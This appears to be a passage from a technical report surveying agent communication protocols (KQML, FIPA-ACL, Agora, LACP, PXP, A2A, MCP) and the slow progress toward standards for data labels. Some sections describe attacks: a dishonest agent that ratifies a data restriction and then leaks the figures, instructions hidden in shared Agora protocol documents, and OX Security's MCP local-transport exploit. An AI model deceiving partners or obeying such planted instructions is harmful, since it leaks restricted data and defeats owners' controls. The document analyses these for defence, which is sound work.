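In the late 1990s, critics objected that nobody can test whether an agent complies with these definitions. A standard needs such a test so that engineers can find out which agent broke the rules when a conversation goes wrong. But compliance with "inform" depends on what the agent believes, and an outsider can't determine that for an arbitrary program. Many programs store nothing that resembles a belief, and two programs that store the same data can act differently on it. The objection applies equally to language models, and it is stronger when another company runs the model and reveals only its messages.

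The critics proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. For example, a seller who quotes a price could be bound to honour it for a fixed period. Anyone with a record of the messages could then check whether the seller had done so, without knowing what either side believed.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies a similar idea to A2A by putting bargaining rules into its existing messages in a form that a program can check. For instance, each offer must have a turn number one higher than the message before it, and nobody may change the deadline after the task begins. A comparable rule could keep the manager's Friday deadline fixed throughout a task, if someone entered it correctly at the start.

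Labrou and colleagues agreed that testing for compliance was an unsolved problem, but they thought it mattered less in practice than it seemed. Programmers tended to follow their own intuitive reading of each act, whatever its formal definition. Programmers mostly lacked standard ways to register an agent, find other agents and confirm their identities.

### Why the vocabularies did not spread

The ontologies were a further obstacle because developers had to write them by hand and every agent in a conversation needed the same one. Fleming and colleagues point out that FIPA-ACL's ontology field was only a label, with no procedure for agents whose vocabularies differed. According to Yuan and colleagues, the vocabularies were too rigid for open-ended work, expensive to maintain and poorly suited to the interfaces web developers were adopting.

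There was also little incentive to persist. Systems using different versions of KQML generally couldn't communicate with each other. Labrou and colleagues thought this was mainly because research groups gained nothing from making them compatible. No major company had shown an interest in agent languages by 1999, and no internet standards body was working on them.

Language models remove part of the obstacle because they can read a definition they have never seen and start using it. Newer proposals rely on this ability.

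### Security in the older languages

Neither language had adequate security. In *Secret Agents*, Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield (1995) proposed an addition to KQML that would let agents verify a sender, encrypt a message, and detect tampering or the reuse of an old message. They deliberately made it independent of the messages' meaning so it would suit any kind of conversation. *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language* (1998) still described the standards as lacking what agents needed to cooperate securely, and proposed authentication and policies on who was authorised to do what.

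FIPA (1998) published a security specification for agent platforms, but it was obsolete by August 2000, and FIPA's record from 2001 lists no successor. A sender could mark a message's envelope with "confidentiality high" and "integrity high" to request that the delivery service encrypt the message and protect it from tampering. These marks resemble the labels in the previous two sections, but they did not restrict what the receiver could do with the contents. *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms* (Poslad and Calisti) states that no developer of a FIPA system had reported using the specification.

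### Agora: a protocol that agents write themselves

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), Marro, La Malfa and colleagues argue that designers of agent protocols face a three-way trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile protocol can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one needs little computation to process each message, and a portable one takes developers little work to adopt.

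A fixed interface for bank data is efficient and fairly portable, but agents can use it only to discuss banking. An ontology can describe almost anything, but developers have to program their agents to use it. Ordinary language is versatile and portable, but agents have to run a model for every message, and the wording may be ambiguous.

Their protocol, Agora, lets agents switch between methods. For frequent exchanges they use conventional programs, and for rare ones they use ordinary language. For exchanges in between, they can agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each message contains and means. The process works as follows:

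1. One agent proposes a format in ordinary language, and the two negotiate until they agree.
2. They save the result as a protocol document and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
3. The sender attaches the hash to each later message, along with addresses where the receiver can download the document.
4. A receiver that doesn't have the document downloads it, checks that its hash matches and stores it.
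5. If the exchange becomes frequent, each agent can have its model write a small program to handle it, so that the model no longer has to read every message.

In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asked a weather agent for forecasts. They agreed that each request would contain a place and a date, and each reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the conditions. Negotiating this format and writing programs for it cost $0.043. An exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol had recovered its initial cost by the third use.

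In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests, such as ordering food or booking a hotel. This cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. The saving is substantial, but it is little evidence that the agents understood each other, because a network could cost just as little while its agents misread each other.

Agora can prevent some misreadings. For example, stating the unit in the document stops one agent from taking Celsius for Fahrenheit. But a matching hash proves only that both agents have the same text, and each agent's model interprets that text separately when it writes its program. If the document doesn't specify whether "temperature" is the day's average or its maximum, one program could send the average and the other could treat it as the maximum, even though the hashes match.

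### LACP: signed messages in three layers

Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, take telephone networks as their model. LACP has three layers, which developers can change independently:

- The semantic layer gives each message one of three basic types. PLAN states a goal, ACT calls a tool, and OBSERVE returns a result.
- The transactional layer signs and numbers messages. It can also group several actions so that either all of them happen or none do.
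- The transport layer delivers the messages over any of several network protocols.

Li and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to an ordinary web service and to one that checked LACP signatures. The signature and its wrapping enlarged a 51-byte message to 306 bytes and a 1,964-byte message to 2,560 bytes. Signed requests took about 0.03 milliseconds longer, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. They ran the test on a single machine, so the timings don't include network delays.

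In a second test, an agent built with the popular toolkit LangChain used LACP to call a calculator on a separate server. The agent sent a signed ACT message, checked the signed reply and finished its calculation. The test shows that software written separately can exchange LACP messages, but a calculation leaves little room for misunderstanding.

LACP's semantic layer lets a receiver tell a goal from a tool call, but the goal itself is written in ordinary language. The mail assistant could write "keep the sales figures within finance until Friday" in the goal field and sign it, and the booking agent would still have to interpret it. LACP would reliably identify the sender and detect any change to the words, but it would not check that both agents understand them alike. So far, only argument supports the claim that LACP helps components reach a shared understanding.

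### PXP: stating agreement and disagreement

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) introduced PXP, a protocol for pairs of agents that exchange predictions and explanations. PXP makes each agent reveal its interpretation by comparing the other's answer with its own and attaching one of four tags to its reply.

| Result of the comparison | Tag |
|---|---|
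| Agrees with the prediction and the explanation | RATIFY |
| Disagrees with one of them and changes its own answer | REVISE |
| Disagrees with one of them and keeps its own answer | REFUTE |
| Disagrees with both | REJECT |

An agent may use REJECT only after a minimum number of messages, so that the two agents can try to resolve their differences first. Until then it uses REVISE or REFUTE. The exchange counts as intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. An outsider can check this from the tags alone, which partly answers the objection to KQML and FIPA-ACL, but must still trust that each agent chose its tags honestly and competently.

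*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) tested PXP on two specialist tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, and a database of human diagnoses served as the other agent. In the other, the model proposed ways to synthesise 20 drug molecules, and a chemist judged the proposals. The exchange was intelligible to both sides for 19 of the X-rays (the median of five runs) and 18 of the molecules. With two other chemists, the figures were 19 and 17 molecules.

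Some of these exchanges involved correction. The chemist and the model agreed almost immediately on eight molecules, and on another seven after refutations and revisions. But the definition of intelligible is lenient, since an exchange can qualify even if an agent refutes the other several times and then ratifies once. A second language model decided whether two X-ray reports were consistent, so the tags depended partly on a model's judgement.

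Mestha and colleagues also found that agreement did not guarantee better answers. In the X-ray test, the model could change its diagnosis only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The two further chemists worked without such a check, and the model sometimes accepted their feedback without improving. Two agents can therefore have matching tags and both be wrong. The experiments paired a model with human answers, but two language models that make similar errors may agree too easily.

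### Two more layers for the network

Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, propose two layers above the existing network protocols. The lower layer, for agent communication, standardises the message envelope, the types of communicative act and the common patterns of exchange. Much of this layer already exists in A2A and MCP. The upper, semantic layer would require two agents to agree on definitions before they start a task.

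The agents begin with a handshake. One lists the vocabularies it supports, each with a name and version number, such as `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1`. The other picks one that it also supports, and the first confirms the choice. Every later message must fit that vocabulary. This avoids the weakness of FIPA's ontology field, because the agents find out at once if they have no vocabulary in common.

Before sending a request, the software matches each part of it to a defined term. In the earlier flight example, the vocabulary requires a code for the destination airport, but "New York" fits more than one, so the software sends a formal query about that field. If agents encounter a term that the vocabulary lacks, they can negotiate a definition and add it.

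Fleming and colleagues tested this matching step on 2,002 general questions, many of them ambiguous, and 330 flight bookings. They compared an agent that had to guess, one that could ask a question in ordinary language, and one that used the shared definitions. The table shows how often each agent was right when the request was ambiguous.

| Task and model | Guessing | Asking in ordinary language | Shared definitions |
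|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The paper emphasises the 13 to 72 percentage point gain from shared definitions over guessing. Most developers would at least let an agent ask, and the gain over asking is 5 to 13 points. On flight bookings, the agent with shared definitions also needed only one run of the model instead of about three.

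A further test with Claude Sonnet removed only the list of possible meanings from the procedure. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing, while accuracy on ambiguous flight bookings stayed at 72%. An agent can notice that a traveller hasn't named an airline without seeing a list of airlines, but it may need a list to realise that a question has several readings. A shared vocabulary is therefore most useful for specialised ambiguities, but the people who write it are also most likely to overlook those.

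This is the most direct evidence that a protocol can reduce misunderstanding between agents, but the test conditions were favourable because a program that knew the right answer replied to every query. A real partner may be unsure or wrong. Fleming and colleagues ran each test once and did not check whether chance could explain the differences. They also did not test the handshake between independently built agents, or their proposal for large groups of agents to agree by voting.

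### The manager's rule in a shared vocabulary

In the mail assistant, the planner tells the booking agent that the sales figures are for the finance team only until Friday. Suppose the two agents use Fleming and colleagues' semantic layer with an invented office vocabulary. In this vocabulary, a restriction must state the type of data, the permitted audience, and its end date and time.

"Finance team" matches one defined group. "Sales figures" is ambiguous, because the vocabulary distinguishes signed orders from paid invoices. "Friday" lacks a time. The software queries both points, and the assistant, after checking with Alex, replies that the rule covers signed orders and ends at nine in the morning. The booking agent then receives this message:

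```json
{
  "context": "urn:contexts:office:v1.0",
  "performative": "INFORM",
  "content": {
    "restriction": {
      "data": "signed_orders",
      "audience": "finance_team",
      "ends": "2026-12-11T09:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The exchange has settled two questions that could have caused trouble later. Other errors would get through.

| Problem | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| "Sales" could mean orders or invoices | Yes, if the vocabulary defines both |
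| The assistant's memory has dropped the deadline | Yes, because a required field is empty |
| The memory has changed Friday to Wednesday | No, because Wednesday is also a valid date |
| The memory has lost the whole rule | No, because there is no message to check |
| The booking agent writes "orders rose by a tenth" in the invitation | No, unless the vocabulary covers conclusions drawn from the figures |
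| The booking agent understands the rule and ignores it | No |

The fourth problem is a serious limitation, because the experiments on context compaction showed that summaries often lose restrictions completely. A semantic layer checks the messages that agents send, so it could catch a missing rule only if the vocabulary required a restriction field in every message about sales, even when no restriction applies. An assistant that had forgotten the rule might then fill in "none", but a program could at least compare that entry with the company's own records.

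### A partner that understands and lies

Poslad and Calisti noted that FIPA-ACL's definitions hold only if agents are truthful. An agent that sends "inform" is supposed to believe its statement, but the language cannot enforce this. They recommended encryption and signatures, but these do not ensure that the sender is honest.

The newer protocols have the same limitation. A dishonest booking agent could complete the handshake, ask sensible questions about the manager's rule, repeat it correctly and then send the figures to Marco. Under PXP, it could ratify a rule it intended to break. A false statement can also fit the vocabulary. If a stranger writes that finance released the signed orders on Wednesday, every term is clear, so the semantic layer has nothing to query.

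Some of these procedures give an attacker new opportunities. An attacker can use a clarifying question to extract information, for example if the assistant quotes figures to explain which ones it means. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that agents using Agora can reuse protocol documents from agents they have never met, with no central authority. The hash shows that a document is unchanged, but an attacker may have written it. A model that reads such a document could follow an instruction hidden in it, or write the instruction's effects into the program that handles later messages.

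Fleming and colleagues deliberately did not address attacks of this kind, so an agent that uses a semantic layer still needs labels and an independent check before each action. Shared definitions could make those checks more reliable. For example, a policy that restricts "sales figures" is hard to enforce across two companies until both know which figures it covers.

### When models exchange numbers instead of words

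All these checks assume that agents exchange text or named fields. Developers can also connect two models so that one passes its internal state (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) directly to the other. This avoids converting the state into words and back, and could preserve details that a summary would lose. But the numbers depend on the model that produced them, so a different model generally needs a trained converter to use them.

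Fleming and colleagues allow for exchanges of internal states in principle, since their matching step can link lists of numbers to defined terms. Their experiments used only text, so whether the step would work on internal states is unknown.

A signature or hash would still detect any change to the numbers. A schema could check how many numbers there are, but not whether they encode the manager's deadline. An ordinary program could not detect that "sales" was ambiguous, and a person could not read the record afterwards to find out where the rule disappeared. The sender could attach an explanation in words, as PXP requires, but someone would then have to check that the words matched the numbers.

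Labels would survive better, because software can attach them without understanding the content. If the mail assistant had read Priya's email, its software could label the whole internal state as readable only by Alex and Priya, and refuse to pass it to the booking agent. The manager's rule could be sent separately as a structured message that a program can check. The booking agent would then have the rule's exact wording, but nobody could easily tell whether the numbers sent with it contradicted the rule.

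## Why is there still no standard, and who is writing one?

There is still no standard, mainly because a company that labels its data gains little until other companies' software acts on the labels, and because the owners of the main protocols leave this work to individual developers. Technical obstacles contribute, but researchers have found ways around several of them. By December 2026, several organisations were working on how agents identify themselves and delegate authority, but none had issued a standard for passing on where a piece of information came from and how the receiver may use it.

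### Handoffs inside one program

Developers usually treat a handoff within one program as private code. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built to answer questions from business records. About twenty specialised agents run inside one service, connected by ordinary function calls. Eon turned to a protocol only when some agents had to run outside that service. One held credentials that Buzz should not have, another changed on a different schedule, and customers wanted to add agents whose code Eon would never see.

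This is reasonable engineering, because a team that controls both components can change them together, so a standard saves it little work. Companies may also want to keep some of these handoffs private. Interoperable Context (2026), a letter backed by OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, calls for common formats so that customers can move their instructions and documents from one agent to another. But the letter allows platforms to keep conversation histories and memories private. In the mail assistant, the manager's rule is most likely to disappear in those histories and memories.

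Nobody has standardised the handoff from memory to planner because it happens inside private code. That reason doesn't apply between separate programs, which MCP and A2A were designed to connect, yet there is a gap there too. When Eon put its agents behind A2A, the text of each answer arrived, but the protocol had no standard place for who was asking or for the answer's sources. Buzz would then repeat a figure as fact, and the reader couldn't check it.

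### Fields that a model can ignore

Another explanation is that a language model reads everything as text, so marking a field does not force the model to treat it differently. Ye and colleagues' finding that models largely ignore role tags supports this, as does the weak effect of written warnings in some of the earlier experiments.

Eon ran into a related problem. When a remote agent failed, its reply sometimes had an error message in one field and an empty content field. The software that assembled the model's context tended to drop such replies, so the model received no sign of the failure and answered from whatever it already had. Eon's software now writes every error out as text. At first, this made the model cite one old error on every later turn, so Eon had to instruct it to try the remote agent again.

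So a standard has to specify what the receiving software does with a field as well as what the field contains. This is possible, since FIDES and CaMeL check labels in ordinary software before each action, however the model interprets them. Eon did something similar on a smaller scale by attaching a structured record to each answer, with the database query, the definitions used, the age of each source, a confidence level and any governance flags. The user interface shows the query and the sources to the reader, and Buzz qualifies its answer according to the age of the oldest source. Models' tendency to ignore fields is a good reason to keep enforcement outside the model, but it doesn't rule out a standard.

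### Testing form and testing meaning

Engineers can test whether a message has the right format, but they have no accepted test of whether its meaning has been preserved. For example, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory by APIs.io, checks the structure of the agent cards that companies publish. Of 421 providers with a card, 258 passed every check and 124 failed a serious one, such as by supplying a list where the specification requires an object with named fields. A card can pass every check and still describe a skill that the agent doesn't have.

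The directory's format test may have failed some correct cards. It treats the field name `supportedInterfaces` as an error, but Schifter and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, both give it as the name the current protocol uses.

Meaning is harder to test because the right answer can depend on who is asking. At Eon, "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions, so two agents could report different totals and both be right. A tester who saw only the messages could not tell which total the user wanted.

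The experiments on context compaction got around this by planting a known rule and checking whether it survived. That works for a rule written down beforehand, but it doesn't define what counts as passing for an arbitrary conversation. The lack of a general test is therefore a serious obstacle to a standard for meaning. It is a much smaller obstacle to a standard for labels, because a tester could send an item marked "finance only" through a component and check that the result still has the mark.

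### Who gains from a label?

Eon built its record as an A2A extension, an optional addition to the protocol. An agent lists the extension on its card, the caller asks for it, and the extra data travels in the message's metadata. Google engineers Stephens, Bu and colleagues recommended this approach in *A2A Extensions* (2025), arguing that one fixed protocol may not suit every case.

The approach works for Eon because Eon owns both the sending and receiving agents. Its method for passing on the user's identity works for the same reason. Eon writes the identity into the identifier that A2A uses to group messages into a conversation, and another company's agent would not look for it there. That company's developers also could not look up what Eon's extension means, because A2A has no registry of extensions.

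If Eon's software receives a record that it can't interpret, it discards the record and shows the answer anyway. Schifter explains that agents released on separate schedules often disagree about a format. Discarding the record is a sensible compromise when it contains a list of sources, but it would be dangerous if the record contained a restriction, because the booking agent could discard "finance only until Friday" and keep the sales figures.

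A2A can prevent this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent may declare an extension required, and the interaction then proceeds only if both sides understand it. But a company that required labels today would cut itself off from every partner that had not yet adopted them, so most of the burden would fall on early adopters, who would get little of the benefit.

Payments are an exception. An extension for the Agent Payments Protocol carries verifiable proof that a user authorised a purchase. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the protocol had the support of more than 60 organisations in payments and finance in April 2026, though this does not mean they all use it. Merchants have an obvious reason to want proof of consent, and customers want protection from purchases nobody approved. By contrast,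 a label on the sales figures mainly protects the manager's company, while the developer of the booking agent has to do much of the work.

In a show of hands at an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting in July 2026, 137 participants offered to write or review documents on agent communication, but only 42 said they would implement the resulting protocols (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). This is a further hint of the imbalance, but the comparison is rough because the organisers added the question about implementation during the session and far fewer people answered it.

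### The dispute over MCP's local transport

Protocol owners also tend to leave security to the developers who use their protocols. In April 2026 this led to an open dispute between Anthropic, which created MCP, and the security company OX Security.

MCP's local transport connects a client to a server on the same computer, and the client starts the server program. OX Security found products that let outside users influence what the client runs, which could give an attacker control of the machine. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that the firm's researchers demonstrated this on the live services of six companies. They said their work had produced ten vulnerability records rated high or critical. They traced the problem to Anthropic's original MCP code and argued that Anthropic should fix it there.

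Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and state that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security objected that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the same weakness in official libraries.

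Anthropic's argument is sound for people who set up an agent on their own computers, since the local transport is meant to start a program the user chooses. It is weaker for an online service that accepts settings from strangers, because the person who approves the change may be the attacker. OX Security's best evidence is that several products made the same mistake, much like the five MCP servers that failed to check where a web address led. A safer default in the shared library could have protected many of those products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* also cites more than 150 million downloads, but this is less convincing as a measure of the problem's scale, because one developer may download a library many times and many products never let outsiders change these settings.

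The dispute was about running programs, not labelling data, but the protocols divide responsibility for data in the same way. A speaker at an Agentic AI Foundation event noted that MCP leaves the meaning of returned data to the system's designer. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, the security chief Kevin Paige compares MCP and A2A to a dial tone, which makes a call possible but doesn't establish who has the right to make it.

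This restraint has probably helped both protocols to spread, because developers can adopt them without changing how they manage permissions. It also means that each company solves the same problem in its own way, and the solutions don't work together.

### The case for a standard soon

If every pair of *n* agent frameworks needs its own adapter, developers have to write *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. For 24 frameworks that is 276 adapters, compared with 24 if each framework supports one common format. At the July meeting, Suhas Nandakumar said this is already a problem, with dozens of frameworks each sending messages in its own way.

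Eon's experience suggests that a common protocol reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. A2A saved Eon's developers from writing separate login, retry and task-tracking code for each remote agent, but they still needed about 400 lines of their own code to make the connection reliable. Schifter writes that A2A added new ways for the system to fail, but that Eon would choose it again.

Delay also gives incompatible designs time to take hold. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists nine protocols and related projects for agents, three of which share the initials ACP. Forrester analyst David Mooter calls the situation a "land grab". Some of these projects will probably merge. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, one of the three ACPs, became part of A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Private formats for provenance are harder to merge because outsiders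 may not know they exist. Eon plans to offer its own provenance format as a public proposal.

Security is another argument for a standard, because repeated flaws suggest that many teams will not work out the same safeguards on their own. Cullen Jennings of Cisco told the July meeting that some uses of agents may have no reasonably secure solution today. He saw the IETF's strict security and privacy review as a reason to do the work there.

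### The case for waiting

The strongest argument for delay is that nobody has shown a complete solution for passing authority through a chain of agents. Stephen Farrell made this point at the July meeting, saying that the authorisation information agents would have to pass on is very complicated and that there is no proof of concept that they can handle it safely. He suggested letting others build one first and then standardising what was missing.

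The designs are also changing fast, which makes it hard to choose a stable foundation. In January, according to Raggett (2026), the plan for an IETF working group included a protocol for collaboration between agents, with existing protocols such as A2A as the starting point. By July the proposal had become a framework and a session layer, which would keep track of a long interaction across interruptions and several kinds of media. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP, released five days later, would remove sessions. Supporters replied that they meant a different kind of session.

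A weak standard could be worse than none. If thousands of products adopted a label with only three levels of sensitivity, developers would have to keep supporting it even after they found they needed lists of readers and expiry dates. Eliot Lear warned the meeting that broad frameworks are risky because developers may never deploy them. Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong one, and suggested that what others call fragmentation may just be early experimentation.

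Many engineers also expect several layered protocols rather than a single one. In the Agentic AI Foundation's shopping example, A2A carries the messages, a second protocol defines the checkout data and a third supplies the payment authorisation. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Luca Muscariello of Cisco, one of Fleming's co-authors, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and expects richer semantics to follow.

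These arguments are convincing against a single standard that covers meaning, delegation and security. They are weaker against a small format for labels, because working systems already track labels inside one company's software, and Microsoft and GitHub have tried sending them over MCP. Brian Trammell argued for a similarly narrow approach at the July meeting. He proposed finding the smallest set of building blocks that agents need, perhaps an identifier that travels with the work and simple rules for passing it on.

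### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, is responsible for both main protocols, MCP and A2A. It took over A2A in August 2026 from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, where the protocol had been since Google donated it in June 2025. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

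Having both protocols in one place should make it easier to give them a common label, so that a restriction could carry over from A2A to MCP. The foundation has not announced such a label. SEP-1913, the proposal to annotate data in MCP, was still a draft when last listed. Rijo reports that A2A's stable version in November was 1.0.1 and that 1.1 was a release candidate. In April, the Linux Foundation described plans for A2A that covered interoperability, registries, testing and security advice, but not labels.

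The foundation's specifications bind only developers who choose to follow them. Its director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that "there's a big difference between an open protocol and open standard" and that companies want the whole set of agent software to be open, not just one protocol.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The IETF held a session on agent communication in Shenzhen in March 2026 to compare existing efforts, explicitly without choosing between them. In July, participants at a meeting in Vienna considered whether to set up a working group. They favoured one by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. These votes were not binding, and the chairs sent the scope back to a mailing list for revision. A co-chair compiled the draft minutes with an AI agent, so the names attached to individual remarks are provisional.

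The proposal covered sessions and how existing protocols fit together. It left identity and authorisation to other IETF groups, including the OAuth group. Kathleen Moriarty noted that OAuth had turned out to fit agents poorly and that others had proposed alternatives. Another participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, asked who would keep a lasting record of the person responsible for an agent, since sessions end and credentials expire.

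Some suggestions from the meeting come close to secure semantic propagation. Ted Hardie proposed building the work around context that passes between several parties and across trust boundaries. Jennings suggested dividing the context into parts, with separate permissions for each agent. Artur Hecker thought the standard should cover only descriptive metadata and pointers to the content. Combining these ideas could let the booking agent see a meeting request without the sales figures, but so far they have only been raised in discussion.

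Individual engineers have also submitted drafts, which lapse after six months unless their authors renew them or the IETF takes them further.

- Yao, Liu and Krishnan (2026), in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, propose a layered set of protocols for agents and tools. The June version of *AIPF* points out that A2A defines no model for a chain of delegation, in which one agent passes a task to a second and the second passes it to a third.
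- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite*, propose gateways that register agents, check their credentials and match each request to an agent that can handle it. The two agents then exchange information directly. The draft was due to expire on 30 August 2026.
- Zhou (2025), in *Agent Networks Framework*, proposes digital identities with verifiable credentials, and standard types and encodings for the context that one agent shares with another. The draft covers only agents within one operator's network, and was due to expire on 23 April 2026.

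The IETF (2026) lists two more drafts on authorisation from the March meeting, one about sharing authorisation information between agents. Nobody has to follow a draft, and even a finished IETF standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### W3C, NIST and OWASP

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has had a community group on agent protocols since 2025. The group works on how agents find, identify and cooperate with one another across the web. Anyone can join, and the group's reports are not official W3C standards.

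In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST does not regulate companies, and this kind of guidance is voluntary, although government buyers can write it into contracts.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks in its guide to agentic applications, published in December 2025. The entry covers weak authentication and messages that attackers can read, forge or change. It gives developers and auditors a shared name for the problem, but it is advice and defines no message format.

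| Work | Status | Main coverage | Common data labels | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Current version from July 2026 | Transport, format, access to tools | Draft proposal only | Developers who adopt it |
| A2A | Version 1.0.1; 1.1 in preparation | Transport, format, identity of agents | Private extensions only | Developers who adopt it |
| IETF working group | Proposed; scope under revision after July 2026 | Sessions and context | None agreed | Nobody |
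| IETF individual drafts | Work in progress or expired | Identity, delegation, routing, some sharing of context | None agreed | Nobody |
| W3C community group | Active since 2025 | Discovery, identity, cooperation | None agreed | Nobody |
| NIST initiative | Launched in February 2026 | Security, identity, support for other standards | None agreed | Nobody directly |
| OWASP entry | Published in December 2025 | Risks to identity and messages | None | Nobody |

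These efforts focus most on identity and least on meaning. That order makes practical sense, because a receiver has to know who attached a label before deciding whether to trust it.

### How many organisations use A2A?

The most common figure for A2A is more than 150 organisations. It comes from the Linux Foundation's April 2026 announcement, which counts organisations "supporting" the protocol, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The announcement doesn't define support or give a number of working systems, so a company could be counted for endorsing the protocol without running any A2A agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave the figure as over 150 in late August.

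The same announcement lists Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as platforms with built-in support. This makes A2A available to a very large number of developers, but it doesn't show how many use it. The specification's roughly 25,000 GitHub stars are even weaker evidence of use, because starring a project does little more than bookmark it.

APIs.io's figure of 421 providers is more concrete, since each provider publishes a card that anyone can inspect. The figure covers only companies in the site's directory and misses agents that run privately inside a business, so the true number of users could be much higher. But a published card doesn't prove that another agent has ever sent work to the provider's agent. Thirty-six of the cards are at an old address where current A2A software would not look.

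None of these counts measures how many agents send provenance or restrictions with their messages. To find out, someone would have to count the extensions that agents declare on their cards and test whether the receiving software acts on them.
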